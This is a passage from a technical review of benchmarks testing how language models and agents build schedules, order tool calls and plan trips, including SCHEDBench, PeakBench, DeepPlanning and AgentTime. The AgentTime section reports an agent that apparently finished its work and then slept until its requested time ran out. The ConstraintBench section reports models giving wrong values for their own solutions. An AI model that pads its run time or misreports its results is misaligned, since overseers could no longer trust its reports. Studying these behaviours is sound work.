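PSPLIB's task numbering may explain this pattern. It numbers the tasks of a project so that each task comes after all its predecessors. The plain version therefore lists the tasks in a valid order, and the model can place them one by one. Once the program has shuffled the statements and replaced the numbers with names such as "Methods Audit", the model has to work out a valid order from the precedence constraints. Job shops don't have this problem because the program keeps each job's steps in sequence when it shuffles the jobs, so the text always contains a valid order.

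If this is right, GPT-5.5 scored 82 per cent on the plain projects partly because PSPLIB numbers its tasks in a convenient order, whereas the tasks in a real request seldom come in one.

Sharma and Sharma also changed the names, the phrasing and the order separately. Many models produced almost no feasible schedules even on the plain instances, so feasibility could not show much of the effect. The study instead counted violations per start time written and took the median change between the plain and altered versions of each instance. To estimate how much of the change was due to chance, it also measured how much the violation rate differed among three random renderings of 150 instances.

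Shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect, changing the violation rate by more than chance for five models: Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4. The median change for Llama 4 Maverick was 0.116, or about one violation more or fewer for every nine tasks. Some instances improved and others got worse, so the average hardly changed. New phrasing had an effect beyond chance only on Llama 4 Maverick, and new names had none on any model.

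By this measure, GPT-5.5 was not sensitive at all, with a median change of zero in all three tests. Sharma and Sharma take this as a sign that sensitivity is weakest among the strongest models. But with all three changes applied together, GPT-5.5 produced 106 fewer feasible schedules out of 470, a bit less than a quarter of the total. A loss of that size would leave the median at zero because it affects only a minority of instances. The fall in feasibility, one of the largest in the study, is therefore the more informative figure for GPT-5.5.

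### Time to reason before answering

Results like these also depend on whether the model reasons before it writes the schedule. SCHEDBench's prompt tells the model to begin with the first line of the schedule and to include "no preamble, no explanation, no reasoning". Many current models can still reason in hidden text before the reply starts. A model that doesn't must write the first task's start time before working out any of the others, and it can't correct that time later.

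Sharma and Sharma ran each model on its default settings. Developers choose different defaults for hidden reasoning, which probably affected the scores. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were released seven weeks apart, but GPT-5.4 produced feasible schedules for 3.7 per cent of the instances and GPT-5.5 for 55.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 even scored below the much older Llama 3.3. Yet it could clearly interpret many of the problems, because it ranked first among the nine models also tested on writing solver code.

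*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested direct generation with a much larger allowance for reasoning. Five of the six models could use tens of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, before answering. The 200 problems cover ten fields, from delivery routes to investment portfolios, and each has a solution that the commercial solver Gurobi proved optimal. GPT-5.2-pro did best, giving feasible answers to 65.0 per cent of the problems.

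On ConstraintBench's 20 job shops, the average was 76.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 produced feasible schedules for 80 per cent of them, but for none of SCHEDBench's 262. ConstraintBench's job shops are probably smaller, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. The difference is still a reason not to treat SCHEDBench's zeros as the limit of what those models could do.

Reasoning doesn't always help and has drawbacks of its own. DeepSeek R1, a model built to reason at length, scored only 0.017 on R-ConstraintBench's synthetic set with all constraint types. In ConstraintBench, models failed to return a usable answer 22 times, and in 18 of those cases the model had used its whole allowance on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 13 of the 22. Each problem cost $0.50 to $3 to run, depending on the model.

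Of the problems in ConstraintBench, project planning is the closest to the RCPSP, and on average only 8.3 per cent of the answers to it were feasible. GPT-5.2 did best with 25 per cent, while GPT-5.2-pro got 5 per cent. This seems to contradict the other results, because GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, had handled projects with 200 precedence constraints, deadlines and downtime.

Most of the 1,412 violations in these project-planning answers were of one type, "duration too short", and every model made them on nearly every problem. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstand how durations work in this field, but a disagreement about notation would produce the same errors. Each answer must give a start and finish period for every task. A task that lasts three periods and starts in period 2 occupies periods 2, 3 and 4, so a model could reasonably write 4 as the finish.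 A checker that subtracts the start from the finish gets 2 and rejects the task as too short. If this happened, the 8.3 per cent mostly measures whether the models guessed the right convention, and a sentence in the prompt could have prevented most of the errors.

### How long the feasible schedules are

Feasible schedules can still be poor. Among GPT-5.5's feasible answers in SCHEDBench, the median optimality gap was 10.5 per cent and the mean was 740.6 per cent, so a minority of the answers must be enormously worse than the best known schedules.

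Running tasks one at a time would produce gaps of that kind. The film production with 10 scenes and 5 locations has a best known schedule of 590 hours. Its 50 steps add up to 2,507 hours, so doing them one after another gives a gap of 325 per cent. The gap can be far larger with more machines, because more of the work can overlap. Some of the extreme gaps may therefore come from running tasks one at a time, a method that would have made the infeasible schedules feasible.

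For the weaker models, the gaps measure penalties on nurse rosters, which have no makespan. A roster's score is the sum of its penalties for things like ignoring a nurse's preferences, so if the best known roster has a penalty near zero, an ordinary one can be more than ten times worse. GPT-5.4's median gap of 397.7 per cent comes almost entirely from such rosters, so it is very weak evidence of how the model handles durations and shared resources.

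Median gaps can also favour models that fail often, because infeasible schedules have no gap and so don't count towards the median. One of the Qwen 3.5 models had a median gap of 7.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, but it produced feasible schedules for only 14.3 per cent of the instances, and these were probably the easier ones.

In ConstraintBench, the feasible schedules were generally good. For job shops, the median gap from the optimum was 1.32 per cent, and 45 per cent of the feasible schedules were within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. GPT-5.2-pro came that close on 70 per cent of the job shops. Models that can reason at length therefore sometimes find optimal schedules for small problems, although they can't prove that the schedules are optimal.

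Training can improve direct generation too. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that first learned from solutions produced by specialised solvers, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded better solutions and penalised constraint violations. Across seven NP-hard problems, its average optimality gaps ranged from 1.03 to 8.20 per cent, smaller than those of the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

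The value a model reports for its schedule is less reliable than the schedule itself. ConstraintBench asked each model to report the value it had achieved, such as the makespan or the total cost, and a program recalculated it from the answer. Depending on the model, the reported value was wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct solution but reported 2.3 times its true value. Tso and colleagues warn that these errors matter for agents that decide for themselves whether to accept a solution or keep working on it. An agent that relies on its own calculation could discard a good schedule or stop at a bad one. A program can recalculate the value in almost no time.

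## Agents that decide which tool calls run together

An agent makes a small schedule whenever several tool calls would be useful, even if nobody has asked for one, because it has to choose which calls to make now and which to hold back. The calls are the tasks, and those that run on the same machine share its processor, memory and network connection, which are renewable resources.

### What tool calls need

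A model can often work out from a request which calls depend on each other, but it seldom knows how much of the machine's resources each call will use. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents and found that an agent's own program takes up about 185 megabytes of memory. Running tests or installing packages briefly raises this to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. Peak memory differed by a factor of 13.7 among shell commands, even though they all go through the same tool.

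Which resource is scarce also depends on the kind of work. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents searching a large local document collection kept the processor busy and needed up to 99 gigabytes of memory, while web-search agents mostly waited for remote services.

Ordinary software can handle the dependencies between tool calls. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes LLMCompiler, a 2024 system in which a model plans the calls and a separate program runs each one as soon as its inputs are ready. In *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026), the model receives a placeholder for each result that hasn't arrived, so it can keep writing while the tools run, and software tracks which calls have to wait.

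But starting every call as soon as its inputs are ready ignores capacity and can overload the machine, just as the 9-hour schedule for the five-task project needed more workers than were available.

### Dependencies and start times in PeakBench

*PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can respect both precedence and resource constraints. It treats scheduling as an RCPSP in which tool calls are the tasks, and memory and processor cores are the limited resources. Unlike in the standard problem, the agent has to infer the precedence constraints from the user's request and the tool descriptions. If a run goes badly, the final result doesn't show whether the agent missed a dependency or overloaded the machine.

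Chen and colleagues therefore split the problem into two tests. In one, the model lists which calls must come before which others. In the other, it receives the correct dependencies and only assigns start times.

The benchmark has 300 workflows of 2 to 15 calls, built from about 1,200 tools. To find the true dependencies, the researchers ran each workflow in different orders and noted which orders failed, for example because an input was missing. People checked about 100 workflows by hand, and 94 per cent matched the best structure they could find. The researchers also ran each tool on three different inputs and recorded its duration and its use of the processor, memory, graphics processor, network and disk.

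Edge F1, the score for finding dependencies, combines the share of the model's listed dependencies that are real with the share of real dependencies that it listed. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.839 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 0.663. An invented dependency only makes the work slower, but a missing one can let a call start before its input exists.

Start times are scored mainly on makespan and overload. Overload measures how far the combined needs of the running calls exceed capacity, as a fraction of that capacity, added up over time and all resources. If two calls that need 3 gigabytes each overlap for 2 seconds on a machine with 4 gigabytes, they exceed its capacity by half during that time, so the overload is 1. A simulator replays each schedule on a small, a medium and a large machine, and the scores below are averages over the three.

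### Caution without resource data

Chen and colleagues first gave eight models the correct dependencies but no information about what each call would use. The models' schedules took 11.2 to 13.3 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds for launching every call as early as possible and 15.2 for running one call at a time. The models held some calls back as a precaution, without knowing which ones were heavy, and this cut the overload from 5.865 to between 3.458 and 4.616.

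Part of that remaining overload was unavoidable. Strictly serial execution never runs two calls together but still scores 2.925, so this amount must come from single calls that need more of a resource than the whole machine has. This can happen because the small machine's capacity for each resource was set at a level that up to one call in 20 can exceed.

Running calls together can only add to this amount. On a machine with 4 gigabytes, two calls that need 5 gigabytes each exceed capacity by 1 gigabyte each if they run separately, and by 6 gigabytes in total if they overlap. No schedule can therefore score below 2.925, so it is more useful to compare schedules by how far they score above that minimum. Launching every call at once scored 2.94 above it, and the models' schedules scored 0.53 to 1.69 above it.

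### Scheduling with resource data

The models then received each call's duration and resource needs, along with the machine's capacity. The table gives the overload above the floor of 2.925.

| Model | Edge F1 | Makespan without data (s) | Makespan with data (s) | Avoidable overload without data | Avoidable overload with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.839 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
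| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.807 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| GLM-5 | 0.772 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 1.69 | 0.23 |
| o3 | 0.771 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 1.38 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.764 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 1.43 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.733 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.688 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.663 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 1.66 | 1.24 |

All eight models became faster, and seven of them also overloaded the machine less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, with a makespan of 9.11 seconds and a total overload of 2.938. The best simple rule for list scheduling, which goes through the calls in a fixed order and starts each one when it fits, took 9.13 seconds and reached the floor of 2.925. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only model that roughly matched this rule, which is a very short program. GPT-4.1 was faster than the rule only because it put too much on the machine at once.

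Chen and colleagues conclude that skill at finding dependencies doesn't imply skill at scheduling. Their evidence comes from schedules the models wrote without resource data, when no model could know which calls would conflict. Once they had the data, the models ranked nearly the same on both skills. The four models with the highest edge F1 also had the least avoidable overload, and the other four were in the same order on both measures. Eight models is a small sample, and general ability may explain both rankings, but the results don't show that the skills are separate.

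An experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash tested which data about tool calls help the model avoid overload. Without any of these data, 74.9 per cent of its schedules had no overload. Adding only durations did not change this share, while adding processor and memory needs raised it to 87.6 per cent. Durations show how long two calls would overlap, but not whether there is enough processor capacity and memory to run both at once. The paper also reports that this model's violations fell by nearly half, which is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where its overload rose slightly.

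Resource data can help even when they are inexact. On the medium machine, data with errors of 10 per cent raised the share of schedules without overload by an average of 10.4 percentage points across seven models. With errors of 50 per cent, the gain was 6.0 points.

### Parallel calls and finished work

PeakBench fixes the calls in advance and replays them in a simulator. *TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets agents choose and make real calls, and measures how much of each request they complete. It has 200 requests and 141 tools. A typical request might ask an agent to check holiday dates, suggest destinations, write an itinerary and arrange a hotel. The agent works in turns, and calls it makes in the same turn run in parallel. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, splits each request into parts and judges which parts the agent completed. Its scores had a correlation of 0.84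 with people's scores.

The models date from 2024 and 2025. These are the results of five of them on the harder half of the requests.

| Model | Completed, % | Turns | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.7 | 35.0 | 218 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 343 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.7 | 3.1 | 226 |
| GPT-4o | 45.1 | 2.5 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.4 | 1.05 | 171 |

GLM-4.5 made its calls one after another and completed the most tasks, while GPT-4o made many calls at once and finished much sooner. QwQ-32B put nearly all its calls into a single turn, even when one needed the output of another, so it broke precedence constraints.

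The number of turns is a poor measure of speed when comparing different models. Qwen3-32B needed 3 turns and GLM-4.5 needed 35, yet they took about the same time. Models spend much of the time generating text, and some run on faster hardware than others.

A fairer test compares the same model with and without parallel calls. When Xu and colleagues made GLM-4.5 call tools one at a time, its completion rate rose from 63.1 to 71.8 per cent. The same restriction raised DeepSeek-R1's time from 362 to 424 seconds. A model that makes serial calls can read each result before choosing the next call, whereas with parallel calls it must choose several before seeing any of their results. In an ordinary project, running independent tasks together has no drawback if there is enough capacity, but an agent that does this can lose useful information.

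Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to make better use of parallel calls. The reward depended on both completion and the degree of parallelism. On the harder requests, completion rose from 26.8 to 33.1 per cent and the time fell from 42.0 to 36.1 seconds. Better scheduling was probably not the main cause, because the number of turns fell only from 2.4 to 2.1, while the model wrote less than half as much text and its score for choosing suitable tools rose from 65 to 81 per cent. Xu and colleagues give the number of training examples as 100 in the preprint and 597 in the conference version (2026), but report the same gains in both.

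### Leaving steps out

An agent can also save time by skipping calls. In *LLM-as-Scheduler*, Xiang, Chu and colleagues (2026) use a model to decide which steps of a fixed workflow to skip. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to planning than to scheduling, because the model doesn't assign start times.

In a typical workflow for a programming problem, the model writes several drafts, picks one, tests it and repairs it. On two programming benchmarks, the first draft was already correct for about half of the problems. The later steps fixed roughly another 20 per cent, and the rest still failed.

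Xiang and colleagues therefore check the output after each step. A small program scores it in 0.15 seconds. Weak output continues through the normal workflow, while promising output goes to a large model, which can return it to the user, send it to testing or ask for more refinement.

On MBPP, one of the programming benchmarks, this cut the average time from 134 to 78 seconds, and accuracy fell only from 94.2 to 93.7 per cent. Across three benchmarks, the time fell by 37 to 42 per cent and accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The large model chose the best route in only 66 per cent of cases, but most of its mistakes did little harm, such as testing a program that was already correct. In 2.7 per cent of cases, it skipped a refinement that the output needed. Using the fast score alone, without the large model, cut the time further, to 65 seconds, but lowered accuracy to 86.7 per cent.

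Each decision by the large model took 19 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for an ordinary step. That delay is worthwhile if it avoids several later steps. PeakBench's workflows take about 9 seconds, so a decision that slow would more than triple the total. PeakBench calculates makespans by replaying finished schedules, which leaves out the time a model takes to write them. A list-scheduling rule takes almost no time to produce a schedule.

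Using a model to plan a schedule makes more sense when many runs can share the result. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) describes a model that decides which tools should run on a GPU and which on a CPU. Given measured profiles of the tools, the model found the best assignment from the prompt alone. The system calls the model once per round and uses the same assignment for every run in that round.

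### How well agents know their own speed

PeakBench supplied durations that researchers had measured. An agent's software can estimate the duration of a database query by recording how long earlier queries took. Estimating is harder when the task is work for another agent, such as fixing a bug, which may take minutes or hours.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how well agents estimate and control their own running time on 222 problems from 18 benchmarks, covering coding, computer use, web research and automated research. The main experiments compared Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two ran in Codex, their developers' own agent programs.

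Each agent estimated how many minutes a problem would take, then worked on it in a separate run without a time limit. In another experiment, the agents were told to work for a set period.

| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast (minutes) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median actual time (minutes) | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Typical error of a forecast | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
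| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Runs within 5% of a requested duration | 4% | 39% | 63% |

Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average for both short and long problems, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Fable's and Astra's forecasts were 1.3 to 1.4 times too long on average, but most of their error was scatter in both directions, which no single correction would remove.

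Errors of this size would make a fixed timetable unusable but do less harm to a partial-order schedule, which stores the order of tasks and starts each one when its predecessors finish. Agents can usually work this way because the software notifies them when a call ends. They still need durations to choose a good order and judge whether they can meet a deadline.

Telling an agent how long to work doesn't reliably determine how long a task takes. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same problem, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the problem needed, except on open-ended work. Switching agent programs affected this scaling much less than switching models did.

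Astra also used its time less well than its punctuality suggests. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14, the agent seemed to finish and then explicitly slept, and in 74 it re-checked earlier work. For nearly two thirds of the problems, the longest run scored the same as the shortest. In a schedule, an agent that sleeps until its time is up can delay every task that depends on its result.

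Agents seem to judge elapsed time mainly from timestamps. On a smaller set of 23 problems, the researchers asked agents how long a finished run had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it had the full session, and by a factor of 5.38 after the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues. Without those cues, Fable and Astra were typically off by a factor of about 2.6. A tool that reported the elapsed time made the estimates almost exact.

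A clock helps an agent only if the agent checks it. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable once thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then counted from that check and answered after 15 minutes. Each agent ran each problem only once per requested duration, with the same instruction and at the highest reasoning setting, so the figures may differ in everyday use.

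### Working while something else runs

A good schedule uses waiting time for other work. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can do this when it controls one robot in a simulated kitchen. A burger patty cooks on its own once it is on the stove, so the robot should put it there first and cut the lettuce while it cooks. The test has ten recipes with such delays and ten without, each in ten versions. An attempt succeeds if it reaches the goal within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

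The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all from 2024. GPT-4o did best when it chose one action at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. It succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts without delays and 11 per cent with them. When it wrote the whole plan in advance without reasoning, the figures were 4 and 1 per cent.

Poor use of waiting time explains only part of this gap. Recipes with delays are often longer, and they require more kinds of equipment. In 53.4 per cent of the failures with delays, the main cause was an attempt to use a station that already held an item. Breaking this one-item limit also caused many failures in recipes without delays. GPT-4o usually failed even when it started the self-running steps first, succeeding 16 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent when it didn't. According to *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*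 (2026), which used the same benchmark, many failures come from the simulator's low-level bookkeeping rather than the difficulty of planning around delays.

Newer models do better, but they still succeed less often when actions have delays. In *MemPlan* (2026), GPT-5.1, again choosing one action at a time, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of attempts without delays and 24.7 per cent with them. The paper's own system, which rebuilds a formal planning problem after every step, reached 71.2 per cent without delays and 41.3 per cent with them. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) set a looser limit of three times the minimum number of steps. In its tests with delays, the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts when it chose one action at a time and 72 per cent with the paper's graph-based method.

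Tests with delayed tool results are closer to what agents do on a computer. In *AsyncTool* (2026), agents handle several jobs at once while waiting for results. Stronger models were better at advancing other jobs during the wait and returning to the delayed ones at the right moment, but agents often lost track of unfinished jobs.

Continuing to work while waiting also makes the results harder to use. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests agents that hand work to other agents and carry on in the meantime. All nine agents completed fewer of its 200 problems when results arrived one by one than when they arrived in one batch. Waiting for the batch takes longer, but an agent that carries on has to fit each result into work that may have changed since it made the request.

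## Agents that learn the constraints from tool outputs

An agent that plans a trip rarely knows all the constraints when it starts. It learns the opening hours, fares and number of free seats only by calling the right tools. The constraints existed before these calls, which change only the agent's knowledge.

A tool may report that a museum is closed on Monday because it closes every Monday or because a pipe burst an hour ago. The output looks the same, but the agent should act differently in each case. If the world isn't changing, the agent can look up everything it needs before committing to anything, but otherwise facts go out of date and some surprises are unavoidable.

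### Going back to earlier choices

Suppose a traveller has 500 euros for a weekend and wants to hear a particular concert. The agent finds a train for 200 euros and a hotel for 220, and then learns that the concert costs 90, which brings the total to 510. The concert put the trip over budget, but it is the one item the agent can't replace, so the agent has to reconsider the train or the hotel.

A hotel on the edge of town costs 180 euros and brings the total down to 470. But the last tram there leaves before the concert ends, so the cheaper hotel breaks a time constraint. Keeping the original hotel and taking an earlier train for 150 euros solves the problem and brings the total to 460.

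This is backtracking, as in the solvers, and it is easy here because the agent hasn't bought anything yet. Each item is affordable by itself, like the flight and hotel in the first section, so the agent has to check the whole plan against the budget and the timetable, and recheck it after every change.

*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes the same difficulty in TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark of multi-day trips. The days share one budget and some choices must not repeat, so an early decision can make a later day infeasible. On requests with five or more constraints, an agent using ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time, while the paper's system succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time. The paper's system has a separate planner for each day, which can report that its day is infeasible and how large the shortfall is.

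### Timetables to the minute in DeepPlanning

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on travel and shopping. For each of 120 trips, in Chinese and English versions, the agent has nine search tools and a database of about 7,700 records. It must write a minute-by-minute timetable for up to seven days, with an itemised budget. In the 120 shopping tasks, it must fill a cart at the lowest total price, and coupon rules can make a cart of more expensive items cheaper overall.

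To build a trip, the researchers start with a route and dates and add the user's requirements, such as a flight after 7:00. They then add obstacles that the agent can discover only through tools, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with too few seats. Finally, they adjust the database so that exactly one best solution exists.

A sample plan takes three people from Hefei to Nanjing for two days. This is most of the second day.

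| Time | Activity | Cost for three (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–08:37 | Ride to Nanjing Museum | 21 |
| 08:37–09:00 | Wait for the museum to open | – |
| 09:00–12:30 | Museum | 0 |
| 12:30–13:45 | Walk to a restaurant and have lunch | 159 |
| 13:45–13:57 | Ride to Lion Bridge | 29 |
| 13:57–16:00 | Lion Bridge | 0 |
| 16:00–16:23 | Ride to the station | 58 |
| 16:23–17:18 | Wait at the station | – |
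| 17:18–17:48 | Security check and boarding | – |
| 17:48–18:39 | Train to Hefei | 201 |

If the museum opened at 10:00, everything after it would happen an hour later. The party would reach the station at 17:23, with 25 minutes left for a security check and boarding that need 30. The budget needs similar care, because train fares are per person, hotel prices are per room and a taxi fare covers the whole party. The plan costs 2,923 yuan in total.

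A language model converts each itinerary into a fixed format, and a program checks it. The commonsense score covers eight areas, including opening hours, routes and the accuracy of costs. A plan earns one eighth of the score for each area in which it passes every check. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's requirements and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, and a plan counts as fully correct only if both are perfect.

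These results come from the leaderboard, as of March 2026, on the *DeepPlanning* page of Qwen, the Alibaba team that created the benchmark. All models except the last reasoned before answering.

| Model | Travel, composite score | Travel, % fully correct | Shopping, % fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.1 | 22.7 | 51.4 |
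| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 5.9 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.8 | 0.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 42.1 | 0.4 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.2 has the higher composite score, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more fully correct trips. If a model's errors were spread evenly and independently over the eight areas and the user's requirements, about 31 per cent of GPT-5.2's trips would be fully correct, close to its actual 35. The same calculation gives about 24 per cent for Opus 4.6, well below its actual rate, so its errors must be concentrated in a minority of trips.

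The shopping results in the original January paper are less reliable. In March, Qwen changed several tasks and corrected wrong answers, after which the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning rose from 10.6 to 38.0 per cent.

Models that made more tool calls generally scored higher on the travel tasks. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per trip. It scored higher than GPT-5.1 and worked more sequentially, taking nearly ten times as many turns. This matches the advantage of serial calls in TPS-Bench. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven.

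Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 in travel and 60 in shopping. One attempt can contain several errors.

- Global errors were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. They include overlapping activities, gaps between days and missing the cheapest combination of items and coupons.
- Errors about unstated constraints came to 86 in travel and 21 in shopping. In one example, the agent books a flight for four people when two seats are left.
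- Other errors involved information. Some agents never looked up the travel time between two places, and others retrieved a price of 100 yuan and wrote 150 in the plan.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents lack reliable backtracking and checks of the whole plan. The global errors fit that explanation, but they also include simpler faults, such as choosing the same type of restaurant too often.

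### Constraints that appear only when a plan breaks them

Unlike agents in DeepPlanning, those in *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cannot look up a constraint before planning around it. *AdaPlanBench* gives each of 307 household problems, such as removing wrinkles from a suit, a hidden list of constraints. Some concern the world ("there is no iron at home"), and others the user, who may worry about tools that generate high heat.

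The agent proposes a plan, and language models acting as judges identify the constraints it breaks. A simulated user reveals only those, and the agent tries again. An attempt ends when a plan breaks no constraints, the turns run out, or the agent goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint, which suggests it is repeating old mistakes. To count as correct, the final plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 on whether its tools are available, whether it is physically plausible, whether it achieves the goal and whether it is safe.

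With about 41 hidden constraints per problem, GPT-5 scored highest of ten models at 67.75 per cent, followed by GPT-5 Mini at 61.89. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 34.53 per cent, although 91.21 per cent of its attempts ended with a plan that broke no constraints. Most of its failures were therefore plans that met the constraints but didn't do the job well enough.

Liu and colleagues compared lists of about 21, 41 and 80 constraints, rather than adding constraints one at a time, and performance fell steadily as the lists grew. Plan quality also tended to fall from turn to turn within an attempt. Part of this decline is probably a selection effect, because easy problems end early and only the harder ones reach the later turns. Each problem also gets harder, since each constraint tends to remove one of the more obvious tools.

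Some constraints also rule out more tools than others. A world constraint such as "there is no iron" removes one tool, while a user constraint such as avoiding high heat removes the iron, the steamer and the hair dryer. This may be why models did worse with only user constraints than with only world constraints, and worst with both.

Forgetting the constraints explains little of the difficulty. Listing all the revealed constraints again at every turn raised the share of plans that broke none by roughly 5 to 15 points, but it raised accuracy by less than 3 points for three of the four models. In another experiment, models were told which quality scores were too low and allowed to revise. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that broke no constraints fell by about 20 points for two models and 40 for two others. While fixing the low scores, the models broke constraints that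 their earlier plans had met.

The more accurate models also uncovered more constraints per turn, perhaps because they varied their plans more after each failure. This exploration is low-risk in AdaPlanBench, where a bad proposal only uses up a turn. The benchmark has no durations or shared capacity, so it tests how agents handle new constraints but not how they schedule.

### Acting compared with planning in advance

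Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* that, under certain conditions, planning can't be harder for an agent that has to find the facts itself than for one given a complete description.

The 50 tasks are written in everyday language, and each has a hidden PDDL model that determines which actions are possible. Offline, a language model reads the full description and writes a complete plan or declares the task impossible. Online, an agent has tools for looking that change nothing and a tool for acting. An impossible action ends the attempt.

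In one task, two servers can each handle three units of traffic, called buckets. Each server has one bucket, and a third bucket is waiting to be assigned. The goal is to have all three buckets on the first server and the second server switched off. The shortest plan has four actions: release the second server's bucket, assign it to the first server, assign the waiting bucket to the first server, and switch off the second server. An agent that begins by switching off the second server fails immediately, because that server still has a bucket.

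The argument takes any offline planner and builds an online agent that does at least as well:

1. The agent makes c lookups, which together reveal everything in the offline description.
2. It plans internally, exactly as the offline planner would.
3. It carries out the n actions of the plan and submits the result. If the planner declared the task impossible, the agent declares that instead.

This takes c + n + 1 calls. Four lookups are enough in these tasks, so the server task needs 9 of its 20 allowed calls. The limit for longer tasks is three times the length of the shortest plan, so the longest one, with 63 actions, needs 68 of its 189 calls. So if an agent with enough calls does worse than the same model offline, the cause is in the agent, including the software around the model, not the environment.

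The argument holds only if lookups reveal everything the offline planner knows, which they don't in AdaPlanBench. It requires that the world does not change between the lookups and the actions, and that the outcome of each action is known in advance. Lookups must also use up nothing except tool calls. If the team in the five-task project waited an hour while an agent gathered facts, the project would end an hour later.

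Actions don't have to be reversible, because the agent acts only after its plan is complete. Reversibility matters when the agent can learn something only by acting, such as whether a booking will go through.

The proof also shows only that such an agent exists. The real agents worked one call at a time and didn't know their limit. They also read a different description of the task. The offline description of the server task says that the first server must process all three buckets, while the online overview reads "traffic consolidated onto one server if possible". The goal is the same, but SCHEDBench showed how much rewording can affect a model's schedules.

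The study tested four models on the 40 solvable tasks, using six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online. ReAct was the best online design, or tied for best, for every model.

| Model | Offline, plain prompt (% solved) | Offline, best prompt (% solved) | Online, ReAct (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
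| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

Every model did worse online than offline, and impossible actions caused 84 per cent of the online failures. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, but the offline planners did better without being able to check it at all, so a lack of checking doesn't explain the gap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. Adding a second model call to review each proposed action didn't help, because the reviewer had only the information the agent already had.

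These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of them reasons at length before answering. Each setup was also run only once, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-5.2's 224 calls per trip in DeepPlanning suggest that newer models look things up much more often.

Newer evidence does support the broader point that an agent's design can hold a model back. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) improved a DeepPlanning agent without changing its model, GPT-5.4 mini. A second model repeatedly edited the agent's prompts, tools and workflow and kept versions that scored well. The share of fully correct trips rose from 25.0 to 64.4 per cent, about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on the March leaderboard. The second model used half of the 120 tasks to develop its edits, but the agent also improved on the other 60, where the share of trips with any error fell from 73.3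 to 34.6 per cent. Errors in the order of the route fell from 16.7 to 1.7 per cent.

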